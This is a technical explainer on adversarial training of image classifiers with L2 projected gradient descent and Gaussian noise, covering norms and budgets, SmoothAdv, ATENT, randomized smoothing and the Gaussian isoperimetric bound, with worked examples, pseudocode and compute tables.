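# Adversarial training with L2 PGD and Gaussian noise, and what it does to a network's features

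## The problem, the two kinds of perturbation and the terms used

Adversarial training is used to make neural networks harder to fool. During training, an attacker alters the inputs to raise the network's loss (the number that training is meant to reduce), and the network learns from the altered inputs. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. Some versions limit the Euclidean length of the change and also use random Gaussian noise. Networks trained this way differ from ordinary ones in their resistance to attack, and they also seem to rely on different features of the images.

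An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a model get it wrong. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) added to a photograph a pattern no stronger than the smallest bit of an 8-bit image, and the classifier GoogLeNet changed its answer. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they moved each pixel by a quarter of its range, and a network misclassified 89.4% of the resulting images. They explain this with a linear score w·x over n coordinates, where the weights have average size m. If the attacker moves every coordinate by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score changes by εmn. With thousands of coordinates, small changes to each can add up to a large change in the score.

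### Training as a min-max problem

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the loss L small on average over inputs x with labels y. Adversarial training puts a maximum inside that average:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

In the inner maximization, the attacker holds the network fixed and picks the perturbation δ, within a budget ε, that raises the loss most. In the outer minimization, training adjusts θ to lower the loss on the perturbed inputs. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made this objective the common framework for attacks and defences.

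A low value of this objective carries a guarantee, because if the worst permitted perturbation of an input leaves the loss small, no permitted perturbation fools the network there. But nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network. An attack finds a perturbation with high loss, and another may have higher loss. Mądry and colleagues restarted their attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly. This suggests that the attack comes close to the maximum, though it can't exclude an isolated higher peak.

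In practice, the outer step updates θ using the gradient of the loss at the perturbed input. Danskin's theorem, a result in optimisation, shows that this gives a valid descent direction when the loss is continuously differentiable and the inner maximum is exact. Neither condition holds for common networks, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily in their experiments.

### Norms, budgets and pixel scales

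The L2 norm of a perturbation is its Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. The L∞ norm is the size of its largest coordinate. With three coordinates, the perturbation (0.3, 0.4, 0) has L2 norm 0.5 and L∞ norm 0.4, while (0.3, 0.3, 0.3) has L2 norm 0.52 and L∞ norm 0.3. An L2 budget of 0.5 allows only the first, and an L∞ budget of 0.3 allows only the second. An attacker with an L2 budget can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels a little. According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), an L2 length of 1.0 is enough to change one pixel by 255 brightness levels, 100 pixels by 25, or 1,000 pixels by 8.

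A budget means little without the pixel scale. The L∞ budget that Mądry and colleagues write as 8, on a scale from 0 to 255, is 8/255 or about 0.031 on a scale from 0 to 1. L2 figures are easier to misread, because some papers use a root mean square over pixels instead of the length. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) does this, so its L2 value of 0.005 can't be compared directly with a budget of 0.5 given as a length. All budgets and noise levels below are lengths on the scale from 0 to 1.

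The two main datasets are CIFAR-10, which has small colour images in ten classes, and ImageNet, which has larger photographs in a thousand classes. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) set up a public leaderboard with fixed budgets of 0.5 in L2 and 8/255 in L∞ for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in L∞ for ImageNet. *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues, 2019) used a budget of 3.0 for L2 attacks on ImageNet. The remaining rows of the table follow from these budgets by arithmetic.

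| | CIFAR-10 (32×32 pixels) | ImageNet (at 224×224 pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinates (pixels × 3 colours) | 3,072 | 150,528 |
| L2 budget | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| The same L2 budget spread evenly, per coordinate | 2.3/255 | 2.0/255 |
| L∞ budget | 8/255 | 4/255 |
| L2 length if every coordinate uses its full L∞ budget | 1.74 | 6.09 |
| Typical length of Gaussian noise with σ = 0.25 | 13.9 | 97 |

The L2 budget of 3.0 for ImageNet allows a slightly smaller change per coordinate than the budget of 0.5 for smaller images. An ImageNet image has 49 times as many coordinates, and the L2 norm of a uniform change grows with the square root of that number. The budget would therefore have to be seven times as large to allow the same change per coordinate, and it is only six times as large.

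These budgets are conventions. Croce and colleagues use thresholds from earlier work, which are meant to be small enough that the true label stays the same, and they call robustness to such perturbations necessary but not sufficient. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the L∞ budget for CIFAR-10 is too large to be realistic. In its experiments, even simple detectors identified nearly all images that a standard set of attacks had altered at 8/255.

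### Gaussian noise as the random counterpart

Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ adds an independent normal random number to every coordinate, so its direction is random rather than chosen to cause an error. Each of the d coordinates contributes σ² on average to the squared length of the noise, so the length is close to σ√d. For a CIFAR-10 image and σ = 0.25, that gives 0.25 × √3,072, or about 13.9, nearly 28 times the attack budget of 0.5. The length hardly varies from draw to draw (its standard deviation is about 0.18), so almost no draw lands near the clean image, even though the distribution is centred there. Cohen and colleagues point out that a network trained only on clean images has seen nothing like their noisy versions, so it won't necessarily classify them correctly.

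The noise is far longer than the attack, but the attack does the damage because of its direction. Along any one fixed direction, noise with σ = 0.25 typically moves the image by only about 0.25, and is as likely to move it backwards as forwards. The attacker moves the image the full 0.5 in the direction that damages the network's prediction.

In an early control experiment on MNIST, Goodfellow and colleagues trained one network on adversarial examples and another on images with each pixel randomly shifted up or down by the attack's step size, so the two kinds of perturbation had essentially the same length. Under attack, the first network misclassified 17.9% of inputs and the second 86.2%, hardly better than the 89.4% of a network with no defence. Training on noise drawn uniformly up to the same step size did no better, at 90.4%. They called such noise "very inefficient" as a defence. However,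 their noise was not Gaussian, and its length did not exceed the attack's. The experiment therefore did not test the much longer noise that later defences use.

### Three accuracies

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that a model classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. In 2019 Engstrom and colleagues measured a normally trained ResNet-50, a standard image network, at 76.13% clean accuracy on ImageNet but only 0.13% robust accuracy under an L2 attack with budget 3.0. After adversarial training, the same architecture reached 57.90% clean accuracy and 35.16% robust accuracy.

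Ideally, robust accuracy would be the share of inputs that the network classifies correctly under every perturbation in the budget. Computing this is intractable in general, so researchers report the share that survived the attacks they tried, which is an upper bound on the ideal figure. Because a better attack can only lower this bound, Croce and colleagues run four different attacks in sequence, each on the inputs that withstood the earlier ones, and report any stronger attack result that others find.

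Certified accuracy is a lower bound on the ideal figure. It is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly with a guarantee, at a stated confidence, that no perturbation up to a given L2 length changes the answer. Cohen and colleagues obtain such guarantees for a smoothed classifier, which returns the most frequent answer that a network (the base classifier) gives under Gaussian noise. They run the network on 100,000 noisy copies of each image and accept a chance of at most 0.1% that a guarantee is wrong. On ImageNet, they reached 49% certified accuracy at length 0.5, with 67% clean accuracy. These guarantees apply to the smoothed classifier, not to the base classifier on a single image without noise.

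An upper bound from a weak attack can be badly misleading, usually because of gradient masking, where a network looks robust because the attacker cannot use its gradients to find adversarial examples that still exist. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference and found that seven owed their apparent robustness to masking. They broke six of those seven completely. One cause of masking was randomness at test time, since the gradient for a single random draw is a poor guide for the attack. They also listed warning signs of masking, but in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) showed with a counterexample that a defence can pass that checklist even when its apparent robustness comes from masking.

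Croce and colleagues exclude randomised classifiers, such as those that add noise at test time, from their leaderboard, partly because the output for the same input can change between runs, which changes the meaning of robust accuracy. A network that is given noise only during training is deterministic at test time, so the usual definition applies.

### Representations and features

A representation is a layer's activations for an input, usually those of the last layer before the output. In that case, the output layer is a linear classifier on the representation.

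"Feature" is a looser term that generally means a property of the input that a network encodes. Researchers often model it as a direction in activation space. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) formally define a feature as any function f from inputs to real numbers, rescaled to have mean 0 and variance 1 over the data. For example, f could measure how furry an image looks. For actual networks, they use the activations of the representation layer as the features, and *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) likewise treats each unit of that layer as one feature.

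For two classes with labels y = ±1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label on clean data:

$$\mathbb{E}[\,y\,f(x)\,]\ge\rho \quad\text{for some } \rho>0$$

It is robust if a correlation remains after the attacker has done the worst to each input:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon} y\,f(x+\delta)\Big]\ge\gamma \quad\text{for some } \gamma>0$$

A non-robust feature, in the usual shorthand, is one that is useful but fails the second condition.

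For example, suppose f is an image's position along one fixed direction, divided by the standard deviation s of the data along that direction. An L2 attacker can shift any image by ε along the direction, which lowers y·f by ε/s and reduces the feature's usefulness from ρ to ρ − ε/s. With ρ = 0.4 and ε = 0.5, if the data vary widely along the direction (s = 5), the feature keeps a usefulness of 0.3 and is robust. If s = 0.5, its usefulness falls to −0.6 and it points to the wrong class. The two features are equally useful on clean images, so ordinary training doesn't favor either. Robustness also depends on the budget ε, and at ε = 3 the first feature points to the wrong class too.

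Ilyas and colleagues tested whether real images contain useful fragile features. They perturbed training images slightly until an ordinary network assigned them to another class, then relabelled them with that class. Nearly every label in the new set looked wrong to a person. A network trained on this set still did well on the unaltered test images, so the perturbations must have carried real information about the classes.

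Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that not every adversarial example works through non-robust features, and they cite a construction by Preetum Nakkiran that avoids them. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs" and attributes them to blind spots in one particular set of weights. There is also some doubt about how useful non-robust features are outside the classification task they came from, which *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) examines. The formal definition of a useful non-robust feature is also loose, since it would include a mixture of a robust feature and a useless fragile one, although the relabelling experiment would not have worked with such mixtures.

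### Where the method comes from

Christian Szegedy and co-workers had tried training on adversarial examples before 2014, but this was impractical because each example required a slow optimisation. Goodfellow and colleagues replaced the optimisation with a single gradient step, which made adversarial training fast enough to be practical. Mądry and colleagues then used many small steps, by projected gradient descent (PGD), and linked the procedure to the min-max objective. They trace such objectives back to the statistician Abraham Wald in the 1930s and 1940s, and credit two 2015 papers with earlier versions for neural networks. Their own training limited perturbations to an L∞ ball, while the L2 version uses an L2 ball.

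Noise has a separate history. Cohen and colleagues list proposals from 2017 and 2018 to supplement or replace adversarial training with Gaussian augmentation, which means training on noisy inputs with no attacker. Other groups proposed techniques close to the smoothed classifier but proved nothing about them, and two more proved guarantees that were looser than necessary. The guarantee Cohen and colleagues proved in 2019 is the tightest possible if all we know is how often the network gives each answer under noise.

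Combining the two lines of work produced several procedures that can all be described as "L2 PGD with Gaussian noise". They differ in whether the noise enters the attacker's gradient, the training images, the classifier at test time, or some combination of these. In SmoothAdv, introduced in *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019), PGD attacks the smoothed classifier, and noise enters both the gradient and the training images. In the paper's experiments, standard adversarial training of the base classifier gave good robust accuracy, but noticeably lower certified accuracy after smoothing than SmoothAdv did.

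## How L2 PGD works and where Gaussian noise enters it

All of these procedures use the same attack loop. L2 PGD starts from a perturbation δ, often zero, and repeatedly moves it a small step in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If a step makes δ longer than the budget ε, PGD projects it back onto the L2 ball of radius ε by scaling it down to length ε. Gaussian noise can enter before the loop, at every step, inside the classifier under attack, or after the loop. The position matters because the noise is usually much longer than ε, so projecting the sum of the noise and the adversarial perturbation onto the ball shrinks both.

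### One step of L2 PGD

Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to δ, taken at the current point x + δ. The attacker takes a step of length α along g and rescales the result if it is too long:

$$u=\delta+\alpha\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_2},\qquad \delta\leftarrow u\cdot\min\Big(1,\frac{\varepsilon}{\|u\|_2}\Big)$$

Then the attacker clips x + δ to the pixel range from 0 to 1.

Dividing by the gradient's length gives every step the same length. Campbell, Finlay and Oberman (2020), in *Deterministic Gaussian Averaged Neural Networks*, describe this normalised step as standard. The usual loss is cross-entropy, minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. Its gradient almost vanishes when that probability is close to 1, so an unnormalised attack would barely change the images that the network classifies correctly with the most confidence. Mądry and colleagues, who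 worked with L∞ balls, kept only the sign of each pixel's gradient and moved every pixel by the same amount.

Rescaling u to length ε gives the point of the ball nearest to u. The clipping that follows can't push δ back out of the ball, because the original pixels lie inside the pixel range and clipping can therefore only move coordinates of δ towards zero.

Working through two steps by hand shows what the rescaling does. The example image has only two pixels, both dark enough that clipping has no effect. We set ε = 0.5 and α = 0.4, and δ starts at (0, 0).

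1. The first gradient is (3, 4), which has length 5. Dividing by 5 gives (0.6, 0.8), and a step of 0.4 takes δ to (0.24, 0.32). Its length is 0.4, within the budget.
2. The next gradient is (1, 0), which already has length 1. The step takes δ to (0.64, 0.32), which is about 0.716 long. Multiplying by 0.5/0.716 brings it back to about (0.447, 0.224).

The second gradient had no component along the second pixel, yet the change to that pixel fell from 0.32 to 0.224. Once the attack has used up the budget, a larger change to one pixel means a smaller change to the other. If the gradient stayed at (1, 0), a third step would give about (0.483, 0.128), and later steps would approach (0.5, 0). At that point the perturbation points the same way as the gradient, so the rescaling cancels each new step.

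Salman and colleagues set α = 2ε/T for an attack of T steps, so the combined length of the steps equals the ball's diameter. With T = 1, the single step is 2ε long, and the rescaling always cuts it to ε.

In pseudocode, with f for the network:

```
step(δ, g):
    δ ← δ + α · g/‖g‖
    if ‖δ‖ > ε:  δ ← ε · δ/‖δ‖
    return clip(x + δ, 0, 1) − x

adversarial training on one image (x, y), without noise:
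    δ ← 0
    repeat T times:
        g ← gradient of L(f(x + δ), y) with respect to δ
        δ ← step(δ, g)
    update the weights on (x + δ, y)
```

Salman and colleagues kept ε at zero for the first pass through the training data and raised it linearly over the first ten passes. They applied the attack and the noise to the raw pixels, and did the usual standardisation of the colour channels in the network's first layer. Applying ε = 0.5 to images that have already been standardised gives a different attack budget.

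### Noise before the first gradient

The simplest use of noise is as a random starting point. For given weights, an attack that starts from δ = 0 always follows the same path, and a random start varies that path. Mądry and colleagues drew their starts uniformly from the L∞ ball, and runs from different starts ended at perturbations nearly at right angles to one another.

A small random shift can also help against gradient masking. A ReLU unit outputs zero for any negative input and passes no gradient there, so the gradient at the clean image can be zero or uninformative even when an adversarial example is nearby. For this reason, Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, add a little noise before a one-step L2 attack on toy models.

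```
δ ← σ · z                              z is standard Gaussian noise
if ‖δ‖ > ε:  δ ← ε · δ/‖δ‖
repeat T times:
    g ← gradient of L(f(x + δ), y) with respect to δ
    δ ← step(δ, g)
update the weights on (x + δ, y)
```

Here the noise is part of δ, so it counts against ε. It would not count if the attacker only computed the gradient at the noisy point and then stepped from the clean image. For a CIFAR-10 image and ε = 0.5, the noise fits inside the ε-ball only if σ is below about 0.009. With σ = 0.25, the noise has an L2 norm of about 13.9, and the projection multiplies every coordinate by 0.036.

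After projection, the noise is a vector of length 0.5 in a random direction. The original σ no longer matters, so draws with σ = 0.25 and σ = 1 give the same distribution of starting points. This distribution is almost the same as that of uniform draws from the ball, because in 3,072 dimensions nearly all of a ball's volume lies just under its surface. A large σ in the starting point therefore doesn't train the network to handle images with visible noise.

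Leaving out the initial projection changes little. The first step adds a vector of length α to noise of length 13.9, then scales the sum down to length 0.5, so the result is still almost entirely random. The attack effectively starts with the second step.

### Noise at every step

Langevin dynamics draws random samples from a probability distribution. Each step moves towards higher density and then adds fresh Gaussian noise, which keeps the process from settling at the peak. An attack that uses this method produces a range of damaging perturbations around an image, whereas PGD searches for the single most damaging one.

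Jagatap, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarially Robust Learning via Entropic Regularization*, built a training method on this idea, called ATENT. They give each perturbed image x + δ a density proportional to

$$\exp\Big(L(x+\delta)-\frac{\gamma}{2}\|\delta\|_2^2\Big)$$

up to a cap on the loss. The most likely images have a high loss and lie close to the original. Their update for L2 attacks is

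$$\delta\leftarrow\delta+\alpha\,(g-\gamma\delta)+\sqrt{2\alpha}\,s\,z$$

where z is fresh standard Gaussian noise and s scales it. The update uses the gradient at its natural length and has no projection. The term −γδ pulls the image back towards the original, so γ takes over the role of ε. Training then lowers a running average of the losses along the path. The average gives 90% of its weight to the last point, so in practice the network learns mostly from the end of the path, as it does with PGD.

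Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026), in *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, published in September 2026, use a similar update for a different goal. They want to raise the share of random perturbations around an image that the network withstands, which they call probabilistic robustness. Their attack starts from a completely random image and replaces the hard ball with a penalty on squared distance:

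```
x′ ← random image, each pixel uniform between 0 and 1
repeat T times:
    x′ ← clip(x′ + σ · z, 0, 1)         z is fresh Gaussian noise
    v  ← gradient of c₁·‖x′ − x‖² − c₂·L(f(x′), y) with respect to x′
    limit every entry of v to between −1 and 1
    x′ ← clip(x′ − α · v, 0, 1)
update the weights on (x′, y), with weight proportional to exp(−β·L)
```

The published settings are T = 100, α = 0.3, σ = 0.001, c₁ = 0.3, c₂ = 0.42 and β = 0.001. The weighting in the last line is meant to keep extreme examples from dominating a batch. At β = 0.001 it is mild, since an example whose loss is 10 higher gets only 1% less weight.

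A penalty sets no fixed limit on how far the attack can move from the original image. The attack stops where the penalty's pull back toward that image balances the pull of the loss. This distance is ‖g‖/γ in ATENT, and 0.42/(2 × 0.3) = 0.7 times the length of the loss gradient with the settings of Zhang and colleagues. Because the distance depends on the network's loss gradient, the same penalty holds the attack closer to an image if training flattens the loss around it, whereas PGD can still move the full distance ε. To make comparisons fair, Jagatap and colleagues chose γ so that the final perturbations were about as long as the ε of the models they compared against.

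The penalty applies to the whole displacement, including the noise, so it discourages large noise without setting a hard limit. The published runs use little noise anyway. For Langevin dynamics to sample from the intended distribution, the noise in each step needs a standard deviation of √(2α) per pixel. With α = 0.3 that is about 0.77, but Zhang and colleagues use 0.001. In the main experiments of Jagatap and colleagues, s is 0.001, while exact sampling would need 1. With so little noise, both updates are effectively ordinary gradient ascent on a penalised loss. Zhang and colleagues assume exact sampling in their proofs, so the proofs apply to a much noisier procedure than the one they ran.

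The random starting image doesn't add lasting noise either. It lies at least about 16 away from the original CIFAR-10 image, but each step removes 18% of the remaining distance (2 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.18), so 100 steps erase the starting distance. The image takes about 18 steps just to get within 0.5 of the original, which helps explain why the method needs so many steps. Zhang and colleagues list the extra computing time as a limitation.

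Jagatap and colleagues also ran ATENT with much stronger noise to train networks for smoothing. They tuned the noise to a standard deviation of 0.12 in each step, with ten steps, α = 0.02 and γ = 0.05. With these settings, the penalty removes only 0.1% of the displacement per step, so by their update rule the noise accumulates almost undiminished. Ten independent draws of 0.12 add up to about 0.12 × √10 = 0.38 per pixel, roughly three times the per-step level. Papers on methods that add noise at every step should report the accumulated noise as well as σ.

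The attacker has to keep noise this large out of PGD's projection step. If the attacker added noise with σ = 0.25 to δ before every projection onto a ball with ε = 0.5, each projection would multiply the whole perturbation by about 0.036, including the progress from earlier steps. The attack would in effect restart from a random direction every time.

### An attack on the noise-averaged classifier

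SmoothAdv does this by treating the noise as part of the classifier. The smoothed classifier's majority vote changes in jumps and has no useful gradient, so Salman and colleagues attack the network's average probability for the correct label over noisy copies instead. Writing p(·) for that probability, the attacker solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\; -\log\,\mathbb{E}_{z}\big[\,p(x+\delta+\sigma z)\,\big]$$

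The constraint applies only to δ, so the noise doesn't count towards ε and is never projected. They found that perturbations that lower the average probability usually also change the vote. A steeper softmax would bring the average closer to a true vote but make the problem harder to optimise, and they left open whether it would help.

Nobody can compute the expectation exactly for a neural network, so the attacker draws m noise vectors and uses the gradient of the sample version:

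$$g=\nabla_\delta\Big(-\log\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}p(x+\delta+\sigma z_i)\Big)$$

This estimate is biased, because the logarithm of a sample average is not, on average, the logarithm of the true mean. The bias shrinks as m grows. The full training step is:

```
draw z₁, …, zₘ once
δ ← 0
repeat T times:
    g ← gradient of −log( average of p(x + δ + σ·zᵢ) over i )
    δ ← step(δ, g)
update the weights on the m images x + δ + σ·zᵢ, all with label y
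```

Every step of the attack and the weight update that follows use the same m noise vectors. Salman and colleagues justify this only by the intuition that it stabilises the attack. With the noise fixed, the estimated loss is a fixed function of δ, so all T steps try to increase the same function. Fresh noise at each step would change that function, and with small m the change could be larger than the attack's progress.

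#### The log of the mean and the mean of the log

A very similar objective moves the logarithm inside the average:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon}\; \mathbb{E}_{z}\big[-\log p(x+\delta+\sigma z)\big]$$

Cohen and colleagues had suggested this version and found attacks based on it ineffective. Salman and colleagues argue that it searches for an adversarial example that still fools the base classifier when noise is added, rather than one that fools the smoothed classifier.

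Writing out the gradients makes the difference concrete. If pᵢ is the probability of the correct label on copy i, the SmoothAdv gradient is a weighted sum of the gradients of the individual losses:

$$g=\sum_{i=1}^{m}w_i\,\nabla_\delta(-\log p_i),\qquad w_i=\frac{p_i}{\sum_j p_j}$$

Averaging the logs gives each copy an equal weight of 1/m, whereas SmoothAdv gives most of the weight to the copies that the network still classifies correctly and little to those it already gets wrong.

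Consider two noisy copies and two classes. At first, the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 on one copy and 0.1 on the other. The attacker can reach two perturbations, A and B:

| | Probabilities of the correct label | Copies classified correctly | Log-of-mean loss (SmoothAdv) | Mean-of-log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.9 and 0.1 | 1 of 2 | 0.69 | 1.20 |
| A | 0.9 and 0.001 | 1 of 2 | 0.80 | 3.51 |
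| B | 0.4 and 0.1 | 0 of 2 | 1.39 | 1.61 |

Perturbation A makes the network more certain of its wrong answer on a copy it already misclassified, but doesn't make it misclassify any others. The mean of the log still strongly favours A, because −log p grows without limit as p approaches zero. The log of the mean favours B, which makes the network misclassify the remaining copy.

The two are easy to mix up in code. Campbell and colleagues attack smoothed classifiers, including one trained with SmoothAdv, by summing the gradients of the separate cross-entropy losses, which is the mean-of-log version. If that attack is as weak as Cohen and colleagues found, it will make smoothed classifiers look more robust than they are.

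With m = 1, the distinction disappears, since the mean of a single value is the value itself. SmoothAdv then reduces to adding noise to the image, running ordinary PGD around the noisy image, and training on the result. Salman and colleagues used m = 1 for all their ImageNet training, so the choice of objective can't explain any of their gains there. On CIFAR-10 they trained with m = 1, 2, 4 and 8, and larger values tended to give higher certified accuracy.

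The number of noise samples, m, matters more when SmoothAdv is used as a test attack. With m = 1, it was weaker than ordinary PGD on the base classifier, presumably because a perturbation fitted to one noise draw often fails on others. The attack grew stronger as m increased, up to about 128.

The attack and the weight update also use different losses, whereas in a true min-max problem they would share one. The attack maximises the negative log of the mean probability that the noisy copies give the correct class. The weight update minimises the ordinary cross-entropy averaged over the copies, which is the mean of the negative logs. This mismatch is fairly harmless in one respect. The mean-of-log loss is never smaller than the log-of-mean loss (it is larger in every row of the table), so reducing it also lowers an upper bound on the smoothed classifier's loss.

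Salman and colleagues also tried estimating the gradient without using the network's own gradients. By Stein's lemma, the gradient of the averaged probability equals the average of p(x + δ + σz)·z/σ. This estimate is unbiased and works even if the network returns only a label. However, the resulting attack was weak, and they suspected that the estimate's variance was too high. A rough calculation supports this explanation. For CIFAR-10 and σ = 0.25, z is about 55.4 long, so each term is up to about 55.4/0.25 = 222 long and points in a nearly random direction. When p is close to 1, averaging 128 terms leaves a random error about 20 long, while a bound in the same paper limits the true gradient to a length of about 3.2.

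### Noise after an ordinary attack

The last option is to run ordinary L2 PGD on the base classifier, then add Gaussian noise to the resulting adversarial example and train on it. Salman and colleagues tested this as a comparison for SmoothAdv and called it "Vanilla PGD+noise".

```
δ ← 0
repeat T times:
    g ← gradient of L(f(x + δ), y) with respect to δ
    δ ← step(δ, g)
draw z
update the weights on (x + δ + σ·z, y)
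```

The aim is to train the network on noisy images and make it resistant to small adversarial shifts, since a smoothed classifier seems to need both. The noise doesn't count toward ε if it is added after the last projection. Projecting the sum of attack and noise onto the ε-ball would undo the attack. With σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.5, the attack's L2 norm would shrink from 0.5 to about 0.018, and the rest of the perturbation would be noise.

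The pixel range causes a smaller problem of the same kind. When σ = 0.25, the noise pushes a pixel with value 0.9 above 1 in about a third of draws. If the code clips the noisy image, the noise is no longer Gaussian, as the guarantee for smoothed classifiers assumes. The code should therefore clip the image in the attack step, before adding the noise.

At m = 1, PGD+noise differs from SmoothAdv only in the order of the steps. SmoothAdv adds noise and then attacks the noisy image, while PGD+noise attacks the clean image and then adds noise. PGD+noise therefore computes the attack gradient at points within 0.5 of the clean image but trains the network only on points about 13.9 away from it. The attack searches a region that the training data never cover, and a direction that does damage there may not do so on noisy images. Salman and colleagues compared the two methods with T = 2 and m = 1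 over the same values of ε and σ, and SmoothAdv gave higher certified accuracy overall. The comparison isolates the effect of order quite well because compute, attack budgets and noise levels were the same.

### Network passes per update

A convenient unit of compute is one forward and backward pass through the network on one image. An attack step takes one pass for each noisy copy, and the weight update takes one more for each copy it trains on. Drawing the noise takes almost no compute.

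| Procedure | Does the noise count against ε? | Passes per image and update | With published settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian augmentation, one copy | There is no attack | 1 | 1 |
| L2 PGD with a random start | Yes | T + 1 | 11 for T = 10 |
| ATENT (Jagatap and colleagues) | Softly, through the penalty | T + 1 | 11 on CIFAR-10, 41 on MNIST |
| Probabilistic Adversarial Training (Zhang and colleagues) | Softly, through the penalty | T + 1 | 101 |
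| SmoothAdv (Salman and colleagues) | No | m(T + 1) | 2 on ImageNet, up to 88 on CIFAR-10 |
| L2 PGD, then noise | No | T + 1 | 3 for T = 2 |

The figure for ATENT assumes that each pass along the path gives both the gradient for the attack and the loss for the running average. Jagatap and colleagues also say that ATENT takes about as much compute as PGD. The SmoothAdv figures are for its PGD version. The ImageNet runs took little compute because they used one step and one noise sample, while the most compute-intensive CIFAR-10 runs used ten steps and eight samples.

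For a fixed number of passes, SmoothAdv can take more steps only by using fewer samples. Eight passes allow seven steps with one sample, three steps with two samples, or one step with four. More steps search the ball more thoroughly, and more samples give a better estimate of the direction to search in.

Training on CIFAR-10 took Salman and colleagues between a few hours and a few days on one GPU of the time, depending on T and m. Zhang and colleagues report about seven minutes per epoch on a much newer GPU, or nearly twelve hours for all 100 epochs. Testing a smoothed classifier also takes a lot of computation. An attack with 20 steps and 128 noise samples requires 2,560 passes through the network per image, in addition to the 100,000 forward passes used for each prediction.

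## Theory of how Gaussian noise and worst-case L2 perturbations are related

Gaussian noise rarely points in the direction an attacker would choose, but the share of noisy copies that a network misclassifies is closely related to how far an attacker has to move the image. If the decision boundary is flat, the error rate under noise determines that distance exactly. For boundaries of any shape, one theorem shows that errors in noise imply adversarial examples close to the noisy images, and another gives a robustness guarantee for the smoothed classifier when the error rate is low.

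### A flat decision boundary

Suppose a network classifies an image correctly and the decision boundary is a flat surface at distance D. The shortest successful attack moves the image straight at the boundary and has length D. Noise causes an error only if its component in that same direction exceeds D. This component is a single normal random number with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has, so the error rate μ is

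$$\mu=\Phi\Big(-\frac{D}{\sigma}\Big),\qquad\text{or equivalently}\qquad D=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal number falls below t. For an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, so with σ = 0.25 the boundary is about 0.58 away. On CIFAR-10 the noise is about 13.9 long, so a network that fails on 1% of noisy copies has an adversarial example about 24 times closer than the typical noisy copy. The noise is this long only because the images have so many dimensions. With three coordinates, it would typically be 0.43 long, and the boundary would lie beyond it.

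Moving the decision boundary farther from an input requires very low error rates under Gaussian noise. At σ = 0.25, a distance of 0.5 corresponds to an error rate of 2.3%, and a distance of 1.0 to 0.003%.

The formula predicts the distance to the nearest error fairly well, even though neural networks don't have flat boundaries. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer et al., 2019) measured the σ at which a network misclassified 1% of the noisy copies of each test image from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then used PGD to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance was close to the predicted 2.33σ. The largest deviation came from a CIFAR-10 network adversarially trained against L∞ attacks, where the nearest errors PGD found were farther away than predicted. PGD can miss closer errors, so some of that extra distance may not be real.

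The formula can also fail badly on single images. With σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle", so the formula predicts a distance of about 0.25 to the boundary of that class. An attack aimed at this label succeeded at a distance of 0.19, reasonably close to the prediction. But an attack free to choose any wrong label reached "indri" at 0.024, a tenth of the predicted distance.

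Ford and colleagues found an exception in the other direction on MNIST. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network resists small L∞ attacks, but its accuracy under Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 was 78.2%, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary network. Earlier work had observed that this network thresholds its input pixels, which makes its decision boundary far from flat.

### From errors in noise to nearby adversarial examples

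For a curved boundary, Ford and colleagues use the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality. By the ordinary isoperimetric inequality, a disc has the shortest perimeter of all plane shapes with the same area. When Gaussian probability replaces area, the optimal shape is a half-space (everything on one side of a flat surface). Among all regions with the same Gaussian probability, a half-space gains the least probability when extended by a distance ε in every direction.

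Let E be the set of inputs that the network gets wrong, and let μ be the probability that a noisy copy of an image lands in E. The inequality says that

$$\Pr\big[\text{a noisy copy lies within } \varepsilon \text{ of } E\big]\;\ge\;\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(\mu)+\frac{\varepsilon}{\sigma}\Big)$$

With σ = 0.25 and an error rate μ of 1%, at least 9% of noisy copies lie within 0.25 of an error, and at least 37% lie within 0.5. This lower bound reaches one half at ε = −σΦ⁻¹(μ), which is 0.58 here. The median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error is therefore at most 0.58 for any error set E, and it equals 0.58 when E is a half-space.

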